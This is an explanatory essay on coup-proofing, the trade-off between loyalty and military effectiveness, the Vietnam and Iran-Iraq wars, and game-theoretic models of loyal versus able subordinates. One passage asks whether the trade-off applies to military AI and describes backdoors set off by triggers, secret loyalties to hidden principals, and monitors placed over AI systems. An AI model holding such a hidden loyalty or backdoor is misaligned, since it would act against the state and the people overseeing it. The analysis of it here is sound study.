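# Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness: The Trade-off Between Loyalty and Fighting Power, and Whether It Applies to Military AI

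## What is coup-proofing, and why might it weaken an army?

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for measures a ruler takes to make a military coup less likely to happen or to succeed. A ruler might give important commands to relatives, keep a separate guard force near the palace, or have intelligence services watch the officers. These measures respond to an old problem called the guardianship dilemma. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat enemies at home and abroad, but an army that strong can also overthrow the ruler. The ruler must therefore either build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and remain vulnerable to those other enemies.

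McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, find the same thought in Machiavelli's advice on mercenary captains: a capable captain will seek his own greatness at his employer's expense, while an incapable one "ruins you in the ordinary way". Costa Rica and a few remote island states avoid the problem by having no army. Most rulers cannot do that, and their own soldiers are a real danger to them. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell 2017) examines over 500 leaders who lost office by irregular means and finds that coups removed more of them than all other causes combined, including rebellion, assassination and foreign intervention.

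Elected governments have felt the same fear. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, gives the early United States as an example. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the new government had cut the Continental Army to 700 men. It soon cut again, to 80 privates guarding stores at Fort Pitt and West Point, with no officer above the rank of captain. It made these cuts while European empires still held territory on its borders.

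This argument is weaker than it looks. McMahon and Slantchev, who set it out to criticise it, point out that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. If those enemies are dangerous enough, the general may prefer to stay loyal, so a grave threat can make a strong army safer to have, provided the ruler judges the threat correctly. Paine describes a different danger in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. A competent army can often expect to survive the fall of the regime, so it has less reason to rescue the ruler from a popular uprising. On either account, a ruler may still have reason to fear able officers, though not in every case and not only because of coups.

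### Coups, regimes and states

A coup is an illegal attempt by armed or elite insiders to seize control of the state. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups in 1969, described how a small group infiltrates a critical part of the state apparatus and uses it to remove the government's control over the rest. A rebellion, by contrast, comes from outside that apparatus, and an assassination may kill the ruler but leave the same people governing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) reports 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful.

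A regime is the people and institutions that govern a state, and the state usually outlasts them. An army defends both, but a policy can be good for the regime and bad for the state. The political scientist Steven David, whom Powell follows, described two questions a leader might ask about any policy: how it affects the power of the state, and how it affects the leader's own chance of staying in power.

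In the summer of 2014, one of the Iraqi army's divisions was disintegrating as the Islamic State advanced. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki, under pressure to resign and amid rumours of a coup, spread commandos and elite units through Baghdad. These troops, among the best in the country, were positioned to protect Maliki rather than to reinforce the collapsing division.

Coup-proofing can reduce an army's willingness to attempt a coup or its ability to carry one out, a distinction Powell draws in his dissertation. Generous pay reduces willingness. A rival force stationed beside the presidential palace mainly reduces ability, though officers who think their chances are poor will also be less willing to try.

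### How Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia did it

Much of the later literature starts from a list of coup-proofing measures that Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, drew up in 1999. He wanted to explain why Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad were still in power in Iraq and Syria, two countries once notorious for coups. By his count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. He also studied Saudi Arabia and found five practices that all three regimes shared.

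Regimes filled the posts from which an officer could launch a coup with people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or sect. Saddam Hussein married two of his daughters to key officials. Men from his home town of Tikrit were so prominent in the leadership that in 1976 his regime banned public figures from using names that revealed their tribe or place of origin.

However, a ruler soon runs out of people he trusts. Quinlivan calculated the limit for Syria, where Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up about 12 percent of the population, or 120 in every 1,000 inhabitants. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, they would supply 120 × 0.114, or about 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants, but a country in serious internal conflict may need as many as 20. A field army is even harder to staff, because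 filling the lower ranks of a single 10,000-man division takes a community of more than 70,000, even if every man in the age group serves. Saddam Hussein's own tribe was about 0.1 percent of Iraqis. A ruler who wants a large army therefore has to arm people he does not trust, and the remaining coup-proofing measures are ways to manage that risk.

One coup-proofing method is counterbalancing, which means keeping a parallel army that can check the regular one. The Saudi National Guard, for example, recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. In the 1970s the government moved the regular army to new bases along the frontiers and invasion routes, and stationed large Guard units between those bases and the capital. Such a force has to be able to fight, and perhaps beat, whatever disloyal units reach the seat of government, but it doesn't have to be able to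 win a civil war.

A guard force can itself threaten the ruler. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest body of troops in Damascus, and the president had to bring in special forces and part of an armoured division to confront him. The standoff lasted about a month, and Rifaat went into exile in Geneva.

Overlapping security agencies also guard against a surprise coup. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup. The regime then added agencies and gave them overlapping duties, so that they watched one another as well as the army. Its 5,000-strong Military Security Service could place agents in every formation.

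The list surprisingly includes military expertise. All three states built full systems of military education, from cadet academy to staff college, and Quinlivan thought this made coups less likely. He reasoned that a well-trained officer can work out how many units he needs to defeat the guard force, but to get them he must recruit more conspirators and send more messages, which gives the security services more chances to catch him. Talmadge (2016) disputes this in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, arguing that rulers who fear coups often limit military skill because the skills that win conventional battles also make an army more dangerous at home.

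All of this costs money, and regimes also buy loyalty directly. Syria, which had less oil revenue than the other two, let security officials profit from the illicit trade with Lebanon, so they would lose that income if the regime fell.

The evidence that coup-proofing prevents coups is mixed. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so these cases cannot establish that coup-proofing was the reason. The statistical studies that Powell surveys find that it deters coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, is more sceptical. It finds that coups became rarer and rulers stayed in office longer, but the general risk of a coup remained high.

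### What the army may lose

Shortly before Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in 1973, each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal first. Syria gave most of its T-62s to two armoured divisions and the Republican Guard, and sent other divisions with older equipment to make the opening assault. Those divisions had the advantages of surprise and a carefully rehearsed plan. Syria used the T-62s later, in a series of desperate attempts to break through, and the Guard seems to have lost many of its tanks on the third day in an isolated attack by two battalions.

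Quinlivan argues that guard units may be good, with better weapons, longer training and more confidence than the regulars, but that coup-proofing typically does its damage at higher levels of command, where someone has to combine guards and regulars and get the right units to the right place. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. Quinlivan concluded that such states look stronger in published inventories than they are in the field. He also noted that a reliable guard force lets a ruler keep a bigger regular army than one drawn only from people he trusts.

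On this account, coup-proofing reduces military effectiveness, which is how well a force turns its people and equipment into results in battle. Powell adopts a scheme from the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who divide effectiveness into the conduct of individual soldiers, such as their willingness to take the initiative or stand firm under fire, and the work of the organisation, which includes planning, supply and intelligence.

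An army's effectiveness is different from its resources. In 2014 the Iraqi army was far ahead of the Islamic State on every quantitative measure of military capability, yet by some reports as many as two divisions, up to 30,000 soldiers, fled from 800 fighters. Effectiveness is also different from victory, because a clumsy army can beat a skilful one if it has enough of an advantage in troops or guns.

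### The trade-off as a claim

Samuel Huntington, whose *The Soldier and the State* (1957) still shapes the study of armies and governments, thought a government could have an army that was both obedient and skilled if it used the right kind of civilian control. Under subjective control, politicians keep the army obedient by politicising it. Under objective control, they decide the aims of a war and leave operations to the officers, who stay out of politics in return. Huntington believed that officers devoted to their profession would both fight well and defer to civilians.

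Coup-proofing through family ties and party membership is a thorough form of subjective control, so under Huntington's theory it should do harm. His alternative, objective control, also has problems. Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, objects that in many wars nobody can separate political from military decisions as neatly as objective control requires. Talmadge finds it hard to think of any autocracy that has adopted the model, which suggests that the rulers who most fear a coup are the least able to use it. She also finds that armies under equally heavy political interference can differ sharply in how they promote, train and command, depending on the purpose of that interference. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, still describes combining strength with obedience as the field's central concern.

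The trade-off can be stated as a testable hypothesis that, other things equal, the more a ruler protects himself against his army, the worse that army performs in battle.

The condition "other things equal" matters because poor and divided states may have both nervous rulers and weak armies. Coup-proofing and military weakness could then appear together even if coup-proofing did no harm. Cause may also run the other way, if a lost war leaves a ruler with angry officers to guard against. A fair test has to compare armies with similar wealth, weapons and enemies, or follow one army as its ruler adds or removes coup-proofing measures.

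According to Powell, Saddam Hussein reversed nearly all his coup-proofing in 1986, as Iranian troops came within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad, and the Republican Guard went on to fight well. But the reversal may not be the only reason, because the Guard also grew from seven brigades to 28 in the same period and took many of the regular army's competent officers.

The claim could also be true of only some coup-proofing measures. Talmadge expects the harm to come through promotions, training, command and the handling of information, and a pay rise for officers need not affect any of these. If Quinlivan is right about staff colleges, at least one of the measures makes an army better.

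Governments that put AI systems into their armed forces may come to doubt the loyalty of software as well as of officers. An AI model gets its behaviour from training, and its makers cannot read the code to learn what it will do in every situation. An enemy or an insider might plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase in an incoming message. A model might have a secret loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve someone other than its acknowledged principal, the person or institution it is supposed to work for. Training might also produce goals that nobody intended, which is called accidental misalignment. "Disloyal AI" is shorthand for a system that would act against its own state for any of these reasons. A state worried about disloyal AI could restrict what its systems may do, split authority between them or set monitors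 over them, much as Saddam Hussein and Asad did with their officers. These measures might also reduce its fighting power, as they seem to have done in those two cases.

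## How do loyalty measures damage an army's performance in battle?

An army fighting a conventional land war faces three tasks of rising difficulty. Its units must hold together under fire. They must also use basic tactics, which means handling their weapons properly and using the ground for cover. To fight very well, they must carry out complex operations, in which infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft follow a common plan while junior commanders improvise within it. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, grades armies by how many of these tasks they manage. An excellent army manages all three, an adequate one manages the first two, a mediocre one only holds together, and a poor one breaks when it meets the enemy.

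When a ruler fears his officers, he interferes with the activities through which an army learns these skills. Talmadge examines four of these activities: promotion, training, command and the handling of information. Nearly every army has to do all four and can't easily hand them to civilians. Many of her examples of the damage come from the Army of the Republic of Vietnam, the South Vietnamese force that fought the communist North until 1975.

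### Promotion, training, command and information

An army preparing for conventional war promotes officers who win battles or do well in exercises, and removes commanders who prove cowardly or incompetent. Quinlivan found that rulers who fear a coup prefer officers with ties of family, sect or party. Talmadge argues that these rulers often also hold officers back for being good. An officer who can win battles can also plan a conspiracy, and his men and fellow officers may follow him into it. In 1957 the head of the American advisory mission in Saigon complained that efficient South Vietnamese officers kept losing their posts. After the Americans tacitly supported a successful coup in 1963, closeness to American advisers also counted against an officer, although the officers who worked well with the Americans were often the ablest. In 1970 a report for the Pentagon's research agency described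 rank and military skill in South Vietnam as often inversely related.

The harm then spreads down the ranks. Officers who don't know tactics cannot teach them or plan operations that combine several kinds of unit. Soldiers also have less reason to trust a commander with their lives if they believe he got his post through connections.

Training for conventional war is frequent and realistic. It builds up from small units to large ones, because a division can combine infantry, armour and artillery in battle only if it has practised doing so. A ruler who fears a coup sees exercises as dangerous, because they make troops more skilful and give officers an excuse to move armed units to where they could seize power. He may therefore ban live firing, limit how many units can train together, or keep exercises away from the capital. If he stops only the large exercises, his companies and battalions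 may still be competent, but they will not know how to fight together. If he also restricts small-unit training, soldiers may not even learn to handle their weapons.

South Vietnam had the money and facilities to train, and its American advisers made training a priority. In 1966 they proposed a six-week refresher course for every infantry battalion, but only a few battalions took it. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training at all, and only 4 percent did a month or more. American advisers blamed battalion commanders who had no interest in training and found excuses to avoid it. A promotion system that rewarded political loyalty would tend to produce such commanders, but these figures do not prove that fear of a coup was the reason for the lack of training.

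In a conventional army, officers in the field can make decisions without asking headquarters, and no soldier receives orders from two rival commanders. A ruler guarding against a coup instead keeps as many decisions as he can in his own hands and divides the rest among several people. South Vietnam's first president, Ngo Dinh Diem, set up a line of command from his palace straight to the corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers, so that if one force rebelled they could call on the others. Both men also moved commanders often, before any of them could build a following.

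These arrangements slow an army down. A commander who must wait for permission cannot react in time when the enemy does something unexpected. Neighbouring units that report to different superiors struggle to coordinate an attack. An officer who has just arrived has not yet won the support of his troops.

Sharing information creates a similar conflict, because officers who meet to compare battlefield reports could also use the meeting to plan a coup. Armies built for war encourage officers to share information with neighbouring units and report failures upward, but rulers who fear a coup restrict contact between officers and plant informers among them, and officers learn to keep bad news to themselves. The Can Lao, a secret party run by Diem's brother, had so many informers on senior commanders' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own staff officers.

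Units that cannot talk to one another cannot warn or support one another in battle. Restrictions on communication also make it harder to repair the damage from other loyalty measures, because a ruler who never hears why his army lost has little reason to change how he promotes, trains or commands it.

The four practices depend on one another. A ruler is more willing to leave decisions to field commanders if promotion and training have given him able ones, and field commanders can use that freedom only if they know what the units beside them are doing. Threats of punishment can keep badly led and untrained soldiers in their positions for a time, but do not improve their fighting skills. Talmadge treats such coercion as the main difference between a mediocre army and a poor one.

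### The dispute over expertise

Talmadge contradicts Quinlivan on whether training an army well endangers its ruler. Quinlivan thought that rulers who fear coups foster expertise because it makes officers cautious, which would mean that good training doesn't make the ruler less safe and may even protect him. Talmadge's view implies that every improvement in the army's skill adds to the threat.

Quinlivan pointed to Iraq's academies and staff colleges, while Talmadge finds that Saddam Hussein severely limited military training. Both descriptions can be accurate. A staff college teaches individual officers to plan and calculate, whereas field exercises teach whole units to act together, which both a coup and a battle require.

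A military school can also exist without producing much expertise. After the war, several South Vietnamese generals described leading their service schools as a kind of elegant exile for unwanted commanders. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, called the military academy "a dumping ground for inept officers". The number of schools in a country is therefore poor evidence that its ruler wants skilled officers, and Talmadge's argument is stronger on this point. Her cases do not test Quinlivan's other claim, that education makes an officer more cautious about joining a plot.

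### Why rulers accept the damage

A ruler with dangerous foreign enemies may still weaken his army to prevent a coup, even though an invasion can destroy him just as surely. Talmadge explains this choice by how much time a ruler has to correct a mistake. Insurgencies last for years, often far from the capital. Protests take time to become revolutions, and meanwhile the government can negotiate, make concessions or use force. Even a large conventional war rarely begins with a surprise attack that reaches the capital at once. A coup is quick, and whoever moves first may win everything. A ruler who underestimates the risk of a coup seldom gets a second chance, so in peacetime he has reason to guard against coups first, even when his foreign enemies are strong.

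A ruler might try to avoid the choice by building a separate guard force and leaving the regular army free to train. Many rulers build one, but Talmadge doubts that a frightened ruler would rely on it alone, because even a very good guard force cannot be sure of beating an effective professional army. She cites research by political scientist Erica De Bruin, who found that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed but do not reduce the number of attempts.

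Some rulers fear coups more than others, but outsiders cannot observe this fear directly. Inferring it from coup-proofing would be circular, since the fear is supposed to explain the coup-proofing. Talmadge therefore proposes two indicators that observers can check in advance.

A ruler's risk of a coup depends partly on the strength of the regime's political institutions. Where one person dominates both the army and the state, a rival has to arrest or kill only that person and perhaps a few associates to seize power. Military dictatorships are also at risk, because their leaders have shown other officers that a coup can work. Established single-party states and stable democracies have recognised ways to share power and choose new leaders, so their rulers have less to fear from the army.

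The other is the history of relations between rulers and officers. The clearest warning sign is a coup or attempted coup within living memory. Rulers also have reason to worry if they come from a different social group than their officers, if they inherited them from a colonial power or a previous regime, if officers have been openly insubordinate, or if civilians want the army to take over.

These indicators are only probabilistic. In her dissertation, five years earlier, Talmadge had thought it difficult or impossible to predict leaders' choices systematically because they often misjudge their enemies. The Soviet case supports that earlier doubt. Single-party rule should have made Soviet leaders feel secure, yet Talmadge lists their army of 1937–41, the years of Stalin's great purge, among those that adopted coup-proofing practices.

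### North and South Vietnam, 1954–75

Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, tests the theory on two pairs of enemies: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq. Her dissertation explains that she began with 35 pairs of opponents in conventional wars between states from 1945 to 1991. She removed the wars between Israel and its Arab neighbours and between India and Pakistan, because differences in wealth and democracy could account for the results. She then dropped very short wars and wars with poor records, which left nine pairs, and picked two with long wars, good sources and results that older theories could not easily explain. The cases are therefore good for separating coup-proofing from rival explanations, but a poor guide to how much it matters in an ordinary war, because she had set aside the wars that other theories explained well.

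North and South Vietnam were alike in many ways that might affect an army. Both were poor, mostly rural, authoritarian states that emerged from French colonial rule, and their populations were about the same size. Politicians interfered heavily in both armies.

The two governments faced different threats. In September 1954 the South's chief of staff said he could start a coup by picking up the telephone. Diem survived an assassination attempt in 1957, an attempted coup in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two of his own pilots in 1962, before a coup removed him in November 1963. A series of military governments followed. The officers who took control in 1965, Thieu among them, had plotted coups themselves and were just as afraid of one.

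The North had no history of coups. Many of its leaders held senior posts in both the Communist Party and the army, so they had little reason to fear an officer corps largely made up of themselves. They also meant to conquer the South, which required an army that could attack. Party membership helped an officer's career, but the leadership debated whether to favour political commitment or military expertise, and largely chose expertise. Political officers served in almost every unit and generally left combat decisions to the commander. Before an attack, troops rehearsed for between three days and more than a month, first on sand tables and then on replicas of the target made from stakes and string. After the attack, they met to discuss what had gone wrong.

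To compare the two armies in battle, Talmadge chose six battles and campaigns in which American forces played little or no part:

- Ap Bac in 1963
- Binh Gia in 1964–65
- the Citadel at Hue during the Tet offensive of 1968
- Lam Son 719, the South's invasion of Laos in 1971
- the North's Easter offensive of 1972
- the final battles of 1975

She judged each side on the three tasks rather than on casualties, because an army may lose few men either by fighting skilfully or by running away. Northern units generally did much better than southern ones. One weakness of this method is that she assessed both how each government treated its army and how well that army fought.

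The South's 1st Division was the exception, and Talmadge found that it performed almost identically to northern units. It was stationed near the northern border, too far from Saigon to be of much use in a coup. Some of its earlier commanders had sided with Buddhist and student protesters against the government. In 1966 Colonel Ngo Quang Truong brought in three airborne battalions and ended the protests. By then some 50,000 communist fighters had entered the area. Thieu promoted Truong and gave him the division. Truong chose battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises.

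The division belonged to the same state and had the same culture and American ally as the units that fought badly, which weakens any explanation of the South's failures that applies to the whole country. But besides good promotion and training, the division had an unusually able commander and a great deal of combat experience from fighting in one of the most dangerous parts of the country. Thieu's motives are also uncertain. Talmadge infers them from the situation, and Truong had just proved his loyalty as well as his skill.

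Nationalism is an obvious rival explanation for the wider contrast between the northern and southern armies. Many Vietnamese saw the northern leaders as the people who had beaten the French and the southern leaders as a puppet government. Talmadge replies that nationalism may have helped the North mainly by making its government secure, so it didn't need coup-proofing. She adds that the 1st Division adopted good practices without intense nationalism. Her second point is stronger, because popular support could have both protected the northern leaders from coups and given their soldiers a reason to fight. In that case, the two armies would have differed even if Saigon had promoted and trained its officers well.

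She gives a fuller answer to the argument that the North simply inherited a better army from its war against France. That war did leave the communists with experienced troops and a political network in both halves of the country, but the North still had to build the army that later won. Hanoi spent the late 1950s restoring order to a sprawling movement while its leaders argued over priorities, and Diem nearly destroyed its network in the South.

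American aid gave the South an advantage in equipment. Talmadge suggests that it also did harm, because a government that expected American troops to deal with an invasion had less reason to risk creating an army that could do so itself.

### Iraq and Iran, 1980–88

Iraq's army carried out seven coups between 1936 and 1941, and others in 1958, 1963 and 1968. Saddam Hussein helped organise the 1968 coups, which brought his Ba'th party to power, and became president in 1979. One of his generals later recalled that Saddam compared the army to a pet tiger, and that the party had reversed its old saying, "better a good soldier than a good Ba'thist". Saddam promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, though they had never held the commands in between. He also expanded the Popular Army, a party militia meant to balance the regular forces, from 100,000 men in 1979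 to 250,000 in 1980. Bharadvaj and Woods apply Talmadge's framework to Iraq in 1980 and describe a state with serious internal security problems, few serious external threats and an army organised to reduce the risk of a coup.

Saddam sent this army into Iran in September 1980. Iran's army was in poor condition. The Shah, Iran's former ruler, had personally controlled promotions to colonel and above and had removed ambitious officers. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini's government purged the officer corps again, and by one estimate the corps had lost as much as 40 percent of its strength by the time Iraq invaded. Khomeini also created the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force that answered to the new regime.

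Iran nevertheless recovered most of its lost territory by the middle of 1982. Talmadge gives much of the credit to regular units that had received American training in the 1970s and were noticeably more skilled in tactics than the revolutionary volunteers. Iran's leaders credited the volunteers instead and sidelined the regulars. They invaded Iraq in July 1982 and came to rely on mass infantry assaults. The volunteers were willing to die in these attacks, and Talmadge acknowledges that her theory did not predict such cohesion. But they had not learned competent tactics, and for most of the next four years neither army could decisively defeat the other.

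Saddam began making exceptions to his usual controls for the Republican Guard in 1982, and he greatly extended them after Iran captured the Faw peninsula, in the far south of Iraq, in 1986. For Guard units he adopted something close to the war-fighting version of all four practices: promotion by competence, serious training, more authority for commanders and freer communication. He kept the old controls on the rest of the army. From late 1987 Iraq launched five counteroffensives in quick succession. In the first half of 1988 it recovered nearly everything it had lost in the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that August. Guard units fought with more cohesion and skill than they had before 1986, and better than Iraqi units still under the old controls.

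Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, traces the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. He seems to have decided that the Iranians had become more dangerous to his rule than his enemies at home. Throughout the war he still helped choose senior officers and asked about activities and personnel, sometimes in units as small as a platoon. He had relaxed particular controls without giving the army much more independence, so the Guard's improvement does not support Huntington's view that politicians must leave officers alone if they want them to fight well.

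Saddam's choice of units fits the theory less well. Talmadge expects a worried ruler to relax loyalty measures for the units least able to stage a coup, such as a division on a distant border, and the 1st Division in Vietnam matches that description. Saddam chose the Republican Guard, which began as the force protecting the presidential palace and so was unusually well placed to overthrow him. Presumably he accepted the risk because he already trusted the Guard more than the rest of the army. If so, a ruler may allow a unit to become skilful either because it is too far away to threaten him or because he has already made sure of its loyalty.

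### What else changed in Iraq

Comparing Iraq and Iran leaves many possible explanations for how their armies performed. In 1980 Iran was richer and had about 39 million people to Iraq's 14 million. Iraq had far better access to foreign weapons. The two countries also differed in culture, religion and form of government, any of which might affect how an army fights.

Comparing Iraq in 1985 with Iraq in 1988 removes most of these difficulties. Its culture and form of government did not change in those three years, and its population changed little, so none of these can explain a sudden improvement. The regular army provides a further check because it fought the same enemy in the same war. If foreign loans or public anger at the invasion had been enough to improve Iraqi fighting, regular units should have improved about as much as the Guard.

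Even so, the Guard's success had other possible causes. As Powell noted, the Guard had grown enormously and had taken many of the regular army's competent officers. Some of the gap between the two forces must therefore come from this transfer, which improved the Guard at the regulars' expense, so the gap overstates how much the Iraqi army as a whole gained.

Iraq also had outside help and a weakening opponent. It imported about $42 billion worth of arms during the war, compared with Iran's $11 billion, and the United States gave it some tactical intelligence. It had used chemical weapons since 1983. Iran had sidelined its best-trained units and lost huge numbers of men. Iraq's victories in 1988 might therefore have resulted as much from Iran's decline as from Iraq's reforms. This is a good reason to judge armies by what their units could do, as Talmadge does, though it is hard to assess an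 attack without being influenced by its result.

The growing danger from Iran is a more serious rival explanation, because it plainly helped bring about the reforms. It may also have made Iraqis fight harder, regardless of how Saddam handled promotions. Talmadge argues that if danger alone could improve an army, the change should have come well before 1986, since Iran invaded in 1982. The regular units were also in danger, so danger alone does not explain why other units improved more.

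Iraq may also have learned from experience. An account of the war from IDA, an American defence research institute, stresses that the war's length and casualties forced both countries to learn and adapt. But experience alone does not explain why six years of fighting improved most Iraqi units so little, or why Iran's army became worse. Coup-proofing may be part of the reason, since an army that punishes people for reporting bad news will find it hard to learn from defeat. If so, relaxing those controls may have helped Iraq's army learn from its experience.

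The reforms probably contributed to Iraq's recovery, given their timing and the contrast with the regulars. But Saddam changed promotion, training, command and information together, so it is unclear how much each reform contributed. Iran offers limited evidence that the benefits of good training can last despite bad promotions, at least for a year or two. Its regular units went to war under officers whom two successive regimes had chosen mainly for loyalty, yet they fought better than the volunteers beside them, mainly because of their training from the 1970s.

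## When does it pay a ruler to choose loyalty over competence?

Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on the Republican Guard once Iran seemed more likely than his own officers to destroy him. Economists and political scientists have modeled this kind of decision mathematically. They specify who is involved, what each person can do and what each wants, then work out what each would do in pursuit of his own interest. These models show which assumptions the argument for choosing loyalty needs, though they cannot prove that real rulers reason this way.

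### A worked example

Suppose a ruler must choose between two generals. The numbers are invented for illustration. The able general has a 15 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler and, if a war comes, a 20 percent chance of losing it. The loyal general has a 3 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler and a 50 percent chance of losing a war. Let t be the probability that a war comes, and suppose that a ruler who loses a war always loses power. To survive, he must escape a coup and then either avoid war or win it. His chance of survival is:

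- 0.85 × (1 − 0.2t) with the able general
- 0.97 × (1 − 0.5t) with the loyal general

If war is impossible, the ruler is safer with the loyal general, by 97 percent to 85 percent. This advantage shrinks as war becomes more likely, because the loyal general is worse at winning. The two generals are equally safe for the ruler when 0.12 = 0.315t, where t is the probability of war, so t is about 0.38. Above that, the ruler is safer with the able general.

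| Probability of war | General | Ruler survives | State loses a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Able | 81.6% | 4% |
| 0.2 | Loyal | 87.3% | 10% |
| 0.8 | Able | 71.4% | 16% |
| 0.8 | Loyal | 58.2% | 40% |

The last column assumes that a general who seizes power still has to fight the war, and fights it equally well.

When the probability of war is 0.8, the able general is better for both the ruler and the state. When it is 0.2, their interests conflict. Choosing the loyal general raises the ruler's chance of survival by almost six percentage points, but it also raises the state's risk of defeat from 4 percent to 10. This choice harms the state most when the probability of war is just below the threshold. At 0.35, the loyal general raises the ruler's chance of survival by only about one point, from 79 percent to 80, and raises the risk of defeat from 7 percent to 17.5.

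Coups can also harm the state, so the loyal general may benefit it by preventing them. At a t of 0.2, he prevents 12 coups and causes 6 extra defeats in every 100 cases. The state is therefore better off with him only if a coup does more than half as much harm as a lost war.

This argument holds only if the able general is more likely to rebel. If his coup risk were also 3 percent, the ruler's chance of survival with him would be 0.97 × (1 − 0.2t), which is higher than with the loyal general whenever there is any chance of war. Choosing the weaker general would then make both the ruler and the state less safe. A small difference in coup risk would rarely justify the choice either. If the able general's risk were 6 percent, the loyal one would be better only if the chance of war, t, were below about 0.10.

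### Why an able subordinate might be riskier

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) gives one reason for a ruler to choose loyalty over competence. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the paper the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. In the model, a ruler faces an enemy who may be weak or strong, and decides how competent a vizier, or senior subordinate, to hire and how much to pay him. The vizier then finds out what he can about the enemy and decides whether to defend the ruler or betray him. A competent vizier is one who judges the enemy's strength well, so he is also good at judging when he would gain from betrayal.

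Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the enemy is strong half the time, and that a vizier who betrays the ruler gets 10 if the enemy is strong and nothing if the enemy is weak. A vizier who cannot tell which it is would get 5 on average from betrayal, so any salary above 5 keeps him loyal. A vizier who can always tell needs a salary above 10, twice as much. Otherwise he will betray the ruler whenever the enemy is strong, which is when betrayal is most dangerous.

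The ruler therefore hires a less competent vizier than he could have had. But he does not want a complete fool, because a vizier who cannot tell which enemies are weak will waste resources on harmless ones. One of the model's two authors later called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is poor for precise estimates or forecasts.

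McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in this model has no bearing on the ability to defeat the enemy. If an incompetent vizier is also more likely to lose, hiring him to save on salary is much less attractive. Egorov and Sonin explain why one of the two generals might have a coup risk of 15 percent and the other 3 percent, but they leave out the difference in how well the generals fight, which a ruler also has to weigh.

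A subordinate's prospects under the next ruler may also matter. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who does a job, such as running economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be. His loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. A mediocre official may owe everything to the present ruler, and so has more reason to keep him in power than a capable official, who can hope that a new ruler will employ him.

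Neither of these explanations requires the subordinate to be good at organising a coup, whereas Talmadge's simpler argument does, because it depends on military skill being useful to plotters. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. A ruler might deal with a well-informed officer by controlling what that officer learns, but this would do little about an officer whom any future government would gladly employ.

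### Can a dangerous enemy keep the general loyal?

In the worked example, the risk of a coup by the able general stays at 15 percent however likely war becomes. By McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning, that risk should fall as the threat grows, because a usurper inherits the ruler's enemies. When soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, for example, the country still had to deal with the rebellion afterwards.

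The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses the general's social group and competence, and how many troops and weapons to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. After that, whoever is in power faces a threat of size T, which may be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion.

Write θ for the general's competence and m for his resources. His fighting power is θ × m, and his chance of beating an opponent of strength x is θm / (θm + x). The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. Being ruler is worth 1 to the general, and being dead or in prison is worth 0. If he stays loyal and survives, he gets b, the benefit that his social group draws from the existing order. Attempting a coup costs him c. He therefore compares two values:

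- Loyalty is worth b × (his chance of beating the threat).
- A coup is worth (his chance of beating the guards) × (his chance of beating the threat) − c.

A larger threat reduces the value of ruling, because a usurper is less likely to survive, but doesn't change the cost of the coup. The general is therefore loyal when the threat, T, is at least (θm / c) × [θm / (θm + 1) − (b + c)].

McMahon and Slantchev use b = 0.25 and c = 0.30 in their graphs. Suppose the general has a fighting power of 4, which gives him an 80 percent chance of beating the guards and the same chance of beating a threat of size 1. Loyalty is then worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 to him and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34, so he rebels. Against a threat of size 4, his chance of winning falls to 50 percent. Loyalty is then worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10, so he stays loyal. He switches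 from rebellion to loyalty when the threat reaches about 3.3.

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by adjusting the general's resources. If the threat is 4, the ruler would ideally give the general a fighting power of 4, after allowing for the expense, and this is safe. If the threat is 1, he would ideally give the general 3, but that would tempt the general to rebel. The most he can safely give is about 2.2, which lowers the chance of beating the threat from 75 percent to about 69 percent.

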